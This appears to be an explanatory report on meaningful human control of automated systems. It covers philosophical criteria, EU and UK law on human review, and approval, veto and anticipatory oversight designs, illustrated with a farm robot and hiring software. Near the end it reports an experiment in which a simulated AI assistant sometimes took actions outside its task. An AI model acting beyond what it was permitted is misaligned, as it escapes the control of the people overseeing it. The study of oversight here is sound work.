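
Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how closely they bear on an action. A driver's intention to turn the wheel is a close ("proximal") reason, and society's interest in safe roads is a distant ("distal") one. Under their simplest rule, the system follows a closer reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver takes manual control of her automated car but fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes control back, because safety is the more distant reason. A sprayer built on this rule wouldn't spray when the wind was above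 the legal limit, even if the farmer pressed "continue".

### Turning the two conditions into a design

Tracking and tracing are not specific enough for an engineer to build from. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) derive four properties from them that a design team can work on, using self-driving cars and automated hiring as examples.

A system should first have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought to operate, because a tool can be used in ways it shouldn't be, as when a hammer is used as a weapon. For the spraying robot, the technical domain might be dry fields with rows of a certain width, and the moral domain would exclude windy nights beside a neighbour's crops. The robot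 also needs something to keep it within these limits, such as an electronic fence.

Meaningful control also requires people and machines to have compatible models of the task, each other's abilities and who is doing what. A driver may believe the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, which leaves nobody steering. In hiring, what an employer means by "creativity" may differ from what the algorithm measures.

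The third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the algorithm's list has authority but isn't using the ability to judge. A farm worker who must answer for spray drift but may not stop the sprayer has more responsibility than authority.

Finally, the system's actions should be explicitly linked to human decisions. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should also be able to trace the damaged vegetables back to whoever chose the wind limit and whoever decided that one sensor was enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but without records of these links, nobody could check whether that condition is met.

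They consider a system that completely lacks any of the four properties not to be under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee that it is. Each property is a matter of degree, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) considers everyone who influences a machine, not only the machine itself. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, compared it with related ideas such as certification, and derived nine principles. They include tracking and tracing, clear roles for people and machines that share control, involvement of the people affected, and backup in case a part fails, which the earlier theory did not include.

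The framework arranges controllers by their distance from the machine. On the farm, the closest are the farmer, the robot's software and perhaps a technician who can stop the robot remotely. The manufacturer and whoever trains the farmer are further away, and regulators and the public are furthest. Each can improve control in a different way. The farmer learns from experience, the manufacturer can update the software after an accident, and a regulator can change the rules on spraying.

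To apply the framework, a team works through five steps:

1. Identify the parts of the system, including the organisations around it.
2. Work out who or what controls the machine directly, and how they can improve.
3. Do the same for those who influence it from a distance.
4. Follow the chain of control from each person to the machine, checking their knowledge and ability and where backup is needed.
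5. Establish whether the machine acts in line with human reasons, and how people can correct it if it doesn't.

The fifth step is the weakest. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because somebody has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. The framework is therefore good for finding a missing person or backup, but not for deciding how a farm should weigh weeds against vegetables.

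### A standard for the overseer

An organisation that has appointed an overseer needs to know whether that person can do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as the same thing and take its main aim to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

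- **Causal power:** They can change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a right to object if nobody considers the objections.
- **Knowledge of the situation:** They know enough about the system, the risk and the available actions to see what to do and when. Sterz and colleagues call this "epistemic access", and it doesn't require perfect knowledge.
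- **Self-control:** They can decide on any available action and carry it out. Someone who is drunk or badly short of sleep may lack this, as may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** They want to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other interests. A manager who must both ensure fair hiring and invite only the top-ranked candidates has a conflict that may undermine this.

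The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Intentions matter because a lazy or malicious overseer can meet the first three conditions, and so be fully to blame, but still be ineffective.

At three in the morning, the farmer with the stuck sensor had fitting intentions and a working stop button, but did not know about the drift and, being asleep, had no self-control. By this standard, the farm had no effective overseer then. The farmer may still be responsible for deciding the evening before to rely on one sensor.

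A farm can also meet one standard without meeting the other. If the sprayers had independent sensors and stopped automatically, and the sleeping farmer understood their limits, the system could satisfy tracking and tracing without an effective overseer on duty. This is possible because tracking and tracing apply to the whole system, while effective oversight depends on a person in a particular role. The first standard may be enough for a farmer who only wants to prevent drift, but an organisation that has promised somebody human oversight also has to meet the second.

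Giving an overseer a choice in name only may also weaken their sense of responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those with one. These feelings may not match how responsible people actually are, but they matter because tracing depends partly on people recognising their own responsibility.

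*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and adds that good job design can encourage fitting intentions. An interface designer can make the work motivating enough that people want to do it well, but can't prevent ill will.

The four conditions use vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot requires different kinds of power and knowledge from overseeing a university admissions tool. This is reasonable for a general definition, but an auditor can't apply the definition until somebody has written down what "sufficient" means for the system being audited.

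### When reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski's deeper objection is that tracking assumes a system can identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but reasons often fail to determine what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. More information doesn't help, because there is no common unit for measuring the two lives.

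Farming has choices like this. Suppose the farmer can spray tonight, within the legal wind limit, at a small risk to the insects in the hedge. Or the farmer can wait a week, when the weeds will be bigger and need twice as much herbicide, which is worse for the soil. A well-informed and conscientious farmer could choose either, so it is unclear what a robot would have to do to count as tracking the farmer's reasons.

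According to Kozlovski, none of the existing proposals solves this. Normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle a choice. A moral design domain rules out some options but can leave several. Ranking reasons by closeness would require a unit of measurement that may not exist. This last criticism seems too strong, since a rule that safety always comes before convenience needs no such unit. But the rule doesn't help when two distant reasons conflict, as the insects and the soil do.

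The objection also affects tracing. People often try to preserve responsibility by having a system explain its recommendations, so that the person acting on them understands the reasons. Kozlovski distinguishes being open to blame for a decision, being able to justify it, and making a decision that expresses one's own values. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, when the reasons equally permitted choosing patient B. An explanation that cites A's age may show that the system used no improper reason, which may be enough to settle blame. It doesn't let the doctor justify choosing A over B, because other factors favoured B. The doctor may also feel unable to dispute a reasonable recommendation, and so adopt a value judgment that nobody consciously made.

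There are several ways to respond, each with a cost:

- Designers can make a vague criterion more precise, for example by defining "least environmental harm" as the smallest amount of herbicide. The system then has an answer, but the choice of definition is partly arbitrary.
- A person can commit to one of the options and thereby create a new reason for it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes. It is an open question how this would work when a machine is involved.
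- The system can decline to make a recommendation. If such cases are common, it won't be much use.

Kozlovski leaves the choice between them to future research. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had already offered a partial reply. They expected moral boundaries to stay blurred, because some values can't be quantified and people disagree about them. They concluded that people, not AI, must decide when a system may cross those boundaries and whether to use it at all. On tracing, Santoni de Sio has argued that algorithmic explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps. If so, the objection weakens one way to achieve tracing but leaves others, such as training and clear roles.

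The objection refutes the idea that a system under meaningful control always finds the best action. It is much weaker against a modest version of tracking, in which the system stays within the options that reasons permit and a person chooses among them. Reasons clearly rule out spraying next to vegetables in a strong wind, so a robot that does so still fails. When reasons permit spraying either tonight or next week, the farmer can decide in advance which to prefer and record the decision. The robot then follows a person's decision, and anyone who objects to it knows whom to ask.

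### One phrase, many demands

Others object to the phrase itself. The philosopher Scott Robbins, whose analysis Liu and Xu summarise, finds several meanings in each word of "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" may describe the control, the person who has it, or the things in life that people want to keep control over. The human could be the designer, the operator, a government or the person affected. They might control the data that trains a system, the information it receives, its outputs, or whether anyone uses it.

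These demands can conflict. If the manufacturer locks the sprayer's wind limit, the designer gains control and the farmer loses it. If the neighbour can veto spraying, both the designer and the farmer lose some control to the person affected. A supplier could truthfully advertise the sprayer as under human control whichever of the three had more of it.

Calvert agrees that interpretations of "meaningful human control" have diverged, and responds with one framework that includes every kind of controller. This helps a team notice everyone who has influence, but it doesn't decide who should prevail when they disagree. Liu and Xu see some value in the phrase because supporters and critics of autonomous technology can both accept it as a goal. That helps in diplomacy, where people can agree on a goal before they agree on the means. The same broad appeal is a weakness in a contract or safety policy,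 where the phrase is useful only once somebody specifies who controls what, and for which purpose.

### A checklist

The questions below combine the different standards and apply to one system and one purpose at a time. A system that completely fails any of the first six is not under meaningful human control. The seventh applies wherever the arrangement relies on an overseer, and the last two are about whether control can be checked and sustained. Because a system can also fail partially, whoever is responsible should decide before it runs how fully it must satisfy each question, and be stricter where the possible harm is greater.

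| Question | What a failure looks like on the farm |
|---|---|
| 1. Who controls what, and for which purpose? | The brochure promises "human control" and names nobody. |
| 2. Whose reasons should the system respond to? | The settings cover the farmer's costs but not the neighbour's crops. |
| 3. If one important fact changed, would the system's behaviour change with it? | The wind rises and the robot keeps spraying. |
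| 4. Where and when ought the system not to operate, and what keeps it within those boundaries? | The manual advises against windy nights, but nothing and nobody stops the robot. |
| 5. Does one person both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its effects? | The engineer knows the limits and the farmer accepts the blame. |
| 6. Does each person have the authority their responsibility calls for, and the ability to use it? | A worker must answer for drift but may not stop the machine. |
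| 7. Can the overseer change the outcome, see when to act, stay alert and want to do the job well? | The overseer is asleep, or earns a bonus for every hectare sprayed. |
| 8. Where reasons leave several options open, who chose between them, and is there a record? | The robot follows a default setting that nobody remembers choosing. |
| 9. After a failure, who can correct the machine, the training or the rules? | The farmer reports the drift, and the manufacturer has no process for dealing with it. |

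## Checking what the law requires of human reviewers

Much of the law on human review concerns decisions about people, so the farm's hiring software raises more legal questions than its tractors do. If the farm buys a program that scores applications for seasonal work, and a manager looks at the scores before inviting anyone, two laws cover this in the European Union. The AI Act regulates the program and how the farm uses it, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects applicants against decisions that a machine makes alone. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the AI Act's oversight rules don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

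### What the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the farm is the deployer. The oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include software used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

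Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the program, specify safeguards for the farm to carry out, or do both. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, then lists five things overseers must be able to do.

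Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot malfunctions or unexpected behaviour. The farm's manager might need to know that the program learned mainly from the records of workers in their twenties. The manager would then have a reason to check the scores when the program rates every applicant over fifty poorly.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This is the weakest of the five duties, because people can know about a bias and still have it. A manager who has read a warning about over-reliance could still approve the top forty applicants in ten minutes without opening their applications.

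The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean that an applicant is likely to stay until the end of the harvest, or only that they resemble people the farm hired before. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require any particular kind.

Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing works only while the effects can still be undone. The manager can reopen a rejected application the next morning, but not once somebody else has taken the last bed in the workers' house.

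Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene or to stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The safe state matters because stopping a system can also do harm. For example, switching off the hiring program is safe only if somebody then reads the applications in time for the harvest.

Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, this list covers knowledge and causal power fairly well. It barely addresses the other two, since nothing in it concerns whether the overseer is rested or wants to do the job well. It also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it describes what overseers must be able to do but doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. A regulator could check compliance by working through a list of questions or by running experiments on real overseers, and *How to Test for Compliance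 with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts methods of both kinds.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

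Most of the benefit depends on the word "separately". Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent of them. If the second checker trusts the first, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Two checkers also reject more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of those, nearly 10 per cent will be rejected by at least one of them.

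The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception may remove the second checker where a mistake would do the most damage. Under another rule, police who use such a system to identify people afterwards, for example from recordings, must not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on its output.

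### What the deployer must do

A well-designed system is of little use if the farm gives the job of overseeing it to the wrong person. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also sets out these duties for deployers:

- They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.
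- If they have reason to think it poses a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them.
- Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.
- They must tell people when a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

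The last duty means that the farm would have to tell applicants about the program even if the manager read every application with care.

Authority is easy to overlook, because an organisation can appoint qualified people and still ignore them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a British example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A farm manager who can comment on the ranking but cannot invite anyone below the cut-off is in the same position.

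The competence that Article 26 requires of overseers is separate from the AI Act's general duty on "AI literacy", which covers all staff who work with AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU weakened the general duty in 2026, so organisations now have to support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. They needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. A short course for all staff might therefore satisfy the general duty and still leave the farm without a competent overseer.

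### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, delayed the dates when Articles 14 and 26 start to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The articles will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

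The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 will fall under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore sell the farm a hiring program in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as nobody substantially modified the program later. A buyer who wanted Article 14's safeguards would need to put them in the contract. The Omnibus also reduced the AI Act duties for machinery, which affects driverless tractors.

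### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission has begun to explain the high-risk rules but has not yet issued guidance on human oversight. Its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission promises further guidelines on what providers and deployers must do. It has to publish the final classification guidelines by the start of August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists 2027 deadlines for guidance on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale, but none for Article 14, on human oversight.

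Under the draft, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, as the Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that adding a person does not change the system's purpose or area of use. The software company therefore can't escape the AI Act by pointing out that a manager makes the final choice. Wilson and colleagues described an incentive to add a person in name only, and this rule removes that incentive for the AI Act.

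Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider advertises it for high-risk uses, even if the provider's terms exclude them. A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. If the farm takes a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk and sets it up to rank job applicants, the farm may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design the system for effective oversight, which few farms could do well.

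Technical standards are supposed to turn broad duties like "effectively overseen" into specifications that a company can follow, but they are late. The Commission justified the postponement partly by the need to wait for them, according to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. Orrick adds that the Commission must now ask Europe's standards bodies for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. Meanwhile, national authorities have started to write their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA. A provider designing a hiring program today can use such advice, but can't yet count on meeting the law by following an EU standard.

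### When no person decides

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement. It covers any automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 to apply. An organisation has to have made a decision about someone, automated processing has to be the only basis for it, and the decision has to change that person's legal position or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

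So Article 22 would apply if the farm's program rejected applicants by itself. It is less clear whether it applies when a manager approves the program's rejections. In 2017, a working party of EU data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". On this reading, Article 22 still applies if the manager approves every score. The working party also treated the article as a prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they don't know about it.

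The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

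Human review can therefore come before or after the decision. If a person meaningfully reviews the case beforehand, the decision falls outside Article 22. If the farm relies on one of those two exceptions, a person reviews the decision afterwards, when an applicant asks. Reviewing on request takes much less staff time, but it helps only applicants who know they can object and have the confidence to do it.

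People can't object effectively to a score they don't understand. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that says the explanation would reveal a trade secret must put that claim to an authority or court instead of refusing to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected. Article 22 gives the reviewer no matching right, so a manager may see a low score without the reason for it and have little to review.

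### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores people's creditworthiness for businesses such as banks. It might seem that only the bank makes a decision and the bureau just supplies information.

The Court of Justice rejected that division in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Rijo notes that this brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22. The result makes sense, because otherwise the bank making the decision could be unable to explain the score, while the bureau that could explain it would fall outside Article 22.

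The same reasoning could apply outside credit. If a recruitment company scores the farm's applicants and the farm almost always follows the scores, the recruitment company may be making the automated decision, even if a person signs off at the end. But "draws strongly" is a matter of degree. A farm that follows the score nine times out of ten probably draws strongly on it, while a farm that weighs it among several considerations may not.

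The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers officially made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they often followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated when people rely heavily on such recommendations, and that they set up effective oversight. It offers this as practical advice and expressly declines to interpret the law in that document.

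### The Uber fine

A recent Dutch case shows that authorities enforce Article 22. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority investigated Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. It fined the company €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

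The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. Even if the fine is upheld, the case will be of limited help to the farm, because the authority found that Uber had made these decisions fully automatically and so didn't have to judge how much work a reviewer must do before the review counts.

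### The UK test

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

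A British farm may therefore let its program reject applicants, so it has less need for a token reviewer to get around a ban. But it might still appoint one to avoid the safeguards the law requires when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. If the farm could pass off a quick glance as meaningful involvement, applicants would get neither a real review nor these safeguards.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has not finished its advice on the new rules. Its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also asked companies for evidence about AI agents by 20 November, including how they keep logs and who is legally responsible for an agent's use of personal data. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will inform a statutory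 code.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in its report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". As Crick (2026) summarises the committee's test in *Human rights in the loop*, the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This addition is sensible, because an informed and independent manager with 300 applications to finish by noon will still approve most of what the program suggests.

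*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) also criticises large technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. The committee wants the people best placed to prevent harm to be responsible for it, which for the hiring program would often mean the software company. It calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) adds that high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and that organisations would have to disclose and explain their use of systems that significantly affect people.

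None of this is law. The government had two months to respond and made no commitments in that time, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. For now, the committee's test is useful mainly for showing what a sceptical reader would expect from a reviewer.

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and organisations' duties under them begin on 1 January 2027. A company that recruits in both California and the EU may therefore have to review its automated decisions for California eleven months before the EU's new oversight rules apply to its hiring software.

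### Where "meaningful" remains undefined

The EU laws don't define meaningful human review. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, rather than "meaningfully", and doesn't include a measure of effectiveness. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The working party's guidance rules out token reviews but doesn't establish how much more a reviewer has to do. The UK put "meaningful" into its legal test, but how much a reviewer must know and do will depend on guidance and later cases.

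The available definitions also use different tests. The EDPS considers oversight meaningful if it is active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality. The parliamentary committee's definition depends instead on whether the reviewer is informed and independent. Suppose the farm's manager reads every application closely, understands the scores and makes up their own mind, but picks slightly worse workers than the program would have. This review meets the committee's definition but not the EDPS's. The definitions differ because reviews can have different purposes. The EDPS's definition suits a farm that wants fewer mistakes, and the committee's suits applicants who want a person to consider them.

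Many arrangements fall between the clear cases. A manager might spend two minutes on each application, see the score and the applicant's work history, have full authority to overrule the program, and do so once in a hundred cases. Such a low rate could mean that the program is very good or that the manager has stopped paying attention. Neither EU law sets a minimum review time or rate of disagreement that would settle the question.

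Only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act, and it can't rule on the oversight duties until somebody brings a case. Until then, the farm will have to persuade a regulator or court after the event that its review was real. This will be easier if it has recorded what the manager saw, how long they had, and what they were allowed to change.

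## Choosing when people act: approval, veto, later review or limits set in advance

On one farm, the manager has to approve every rejection before the hiring program sends it. On another, the program sends rejections automatically every evening unless the manager cancels them first. Both managers can overrule the program, and both farms may say they have a "human in the loop". But if both managers are ill for a day, the first farm sends no rejections and the second sends all of them.

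### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses this difference to define two kinds of control. A person in the loop must act before anything happens, while a person on the loop can change what would otherwise happen without them.

The type of oversight depends on what would happen without the person, not on how close they sit to the machine or how hard they think. A mandatory signature is a gate even if the manager signs without reading. A supervisor who watches all night and never touches the controls still serves as a switch, because they could have stopped a fault.

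A farm can therefore have either kind of control and still have poor oversight. Baum and Laux note that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but provides no oversight. They define an overseer as someone on the loop who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so they argue that the effective switch the AI Act requires may protect people better than the gate the GDPR seems to ask for.

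On Baum and Laux's definition, approving a decision is never itself oversight. That seems too strict, since a manager who reads every application carefully also prevents harm. But approving decisions does conflict with overseeing the program. A manager who has to approve each rejection is part of the hiring process and under pressure to keep it moving, but is also supposed to step back and notice if the program starts rejecting everyone over fifty. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to do both jobs. They suggest having someone else review the overall results, or showing the manager where their decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

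### The ten levels of automation

Engineers often use a ten-level scale to describe how people and computers share work. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's report on undersea vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
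| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it | The computer acts |
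| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer acts |

Baum and Laux point out that between levels 5 and 6 of the scale, the person goes from having to approve an action to only being able to veto it. The scale doesn't make this change stand out, because it ranks arrangements by how much authority the computer has. If a sprayer finds weeds at 3:00 a.m. while the farmer is asleep, at level 5 it waits until the farmer wakes up and approves, but at level 6, with two minutes allowed for a veto, it starts spraying at 3:02. If a manufacturer moved its sprayers from level 5 to level 6 in a software update, farmers would lose a safeguard that worked even while they slept.

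The scale also leaves out anything the person did beforehand. A level 8 sprayer might run only within a boundary and wind limit that the farmer chose that afternoon.

The evidence doesn't establish that approval is always safer than a veto. *Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences* compared the two arrangements in an unmanned aircraft simulator, with pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. It found no significant differences between the arrangements in performance, workload or awareness of the situation. This doesn't prove that they are equally safe. It may mean that people who are present and paying attention can work with either, in which case the choice matters most when they are absent, asleep or overloaded.

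### At the moment, afterwards or in advance

A person on the loop can act at three times. They can watch the system and intervene before an output takes effect. They can review the records daily or weekly and change how the system behaves next time. Or they can set limits before it runs. Baum and Laux call these synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory control.

Control at the moment happens before an output takes effect, and later review happens after, however much time has passed. Suppose the hiring program makes its decisions on Monday but the farm doesn't send them until Friday. A manager who reads them on Thursday can still stop a wrong rejection, so Baum and Laux count this as control at the moment, with a delay. A farm can therefore turn a later review into a veto by holding the outputs back, provided that the wait harms nobody.

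One machine can combine several arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, so the driver is a gate. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which makes the driver a switch. In an emergency, it brakes too quickly for anyone to correct it, but the driver has some control in advance if they can adjust how sensitive the braking is, perhaps within a range fixed by law. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision one means.

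Baum and Laux distinguish control in advance from ordinary design, which also limits what a machine does later. They count limits as control only if they apply to a system in use, suit a particular setting, and remain open to revision after people see how the system behaved. By this test, a wind limit that the manufacturer builds permanently into every sprayer is a design choice, but one that the farmer sets for a single field and lowers after finding drift on the hedge is control in advance.

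### What to put in the limits

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes four things that such limits should contain. For a spraying robot they might look like this:

- Purposes, including which comes first when they conflict: kill the weeds before they set seed, but protect the neighbour's crops first.
- Boundaries on what the system may do: these fields, this herbicide, and no spraying above a set wind speed.
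- Considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case: if it is unclear whether a plant is a weed, losing a crop plant is worse than leaving a weed.
- Conditions for handing over to a person: stop and call if the two wind sensors disagree.

The strongest reason for setting limits in advance is that some harms are visible only across many decisions. In the paper's example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them, even though supervising students is one of the head's main duties. Someone who approved the refusals one at a time could easily miss this, and someone who reviewed them on Friday would find out a week late. A rule that students come first would have prevented it.

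But the leader would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and people can't foresee everything. The paper therefore proposes a repeating cycle in which a person sets the limits, lets the system run, inspects what it did and revises the limits. The person can also test draft limits in a simulation first. Limits also need something to enforce them.

People asked to set limits in advance may also put off the decision. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated AI assistant that sometimes did things outside its task. Those who set rules beforehand blocked about 40 per cent of these actions, compared with 60 per cent among those who approved or refused every action. But 114 of the 140 rules only told the assistant to ask, and the people who set them then approved most of its requests. The experiment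 is therefore better evidence against rules that postpone the decision than against firm limits.

### Who watches what

The timing of oversight doesn't determine who should act. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight, which differ mainly in what people can change. These layers don't match the three timings exactly, because people who enforce legal duties may also act while the system is running.

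In a hospital, a radiologist can change one report, a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for some conditions. These layers of oversight work best when people pass problems between them. For example, a radiologist who has corrected the same error three times in a week can report it to someone who can retrain the system.

Separate layers of oversight also ease the conflict for the farm manager who approves rejections. A colleague who reviews a month of results, without a noon deadline for processing applications, can more easily see that the program has started unfairly rejecting older workers.

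### Choosing an arrangement

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action to decide where people intervene. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, turns similar criteria into a rule for security software. The procedure below adapts these criteria for general use. It applies to one kind of decision at a time, because the same machine may need different oversight for different decisions.

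1. Can someone undo the effect before it does harm? If so, the system can act first and people can review later. If not, control has to come before the action, as an approval, a veto or a limit.
2. How bad could a mistake be? If a mistake costs little, checking a sample may be enough even when nobody can undo it.
3. Could a person recognise a mistake from what they would be shown? If not, asking for approval adds a delay and a signature but no protection.
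4. Is there time? Compare how soon the system must act with how long a competent person needs to review the case. If the review takes longer, the choice is between limits set in advance and not automating the decision.
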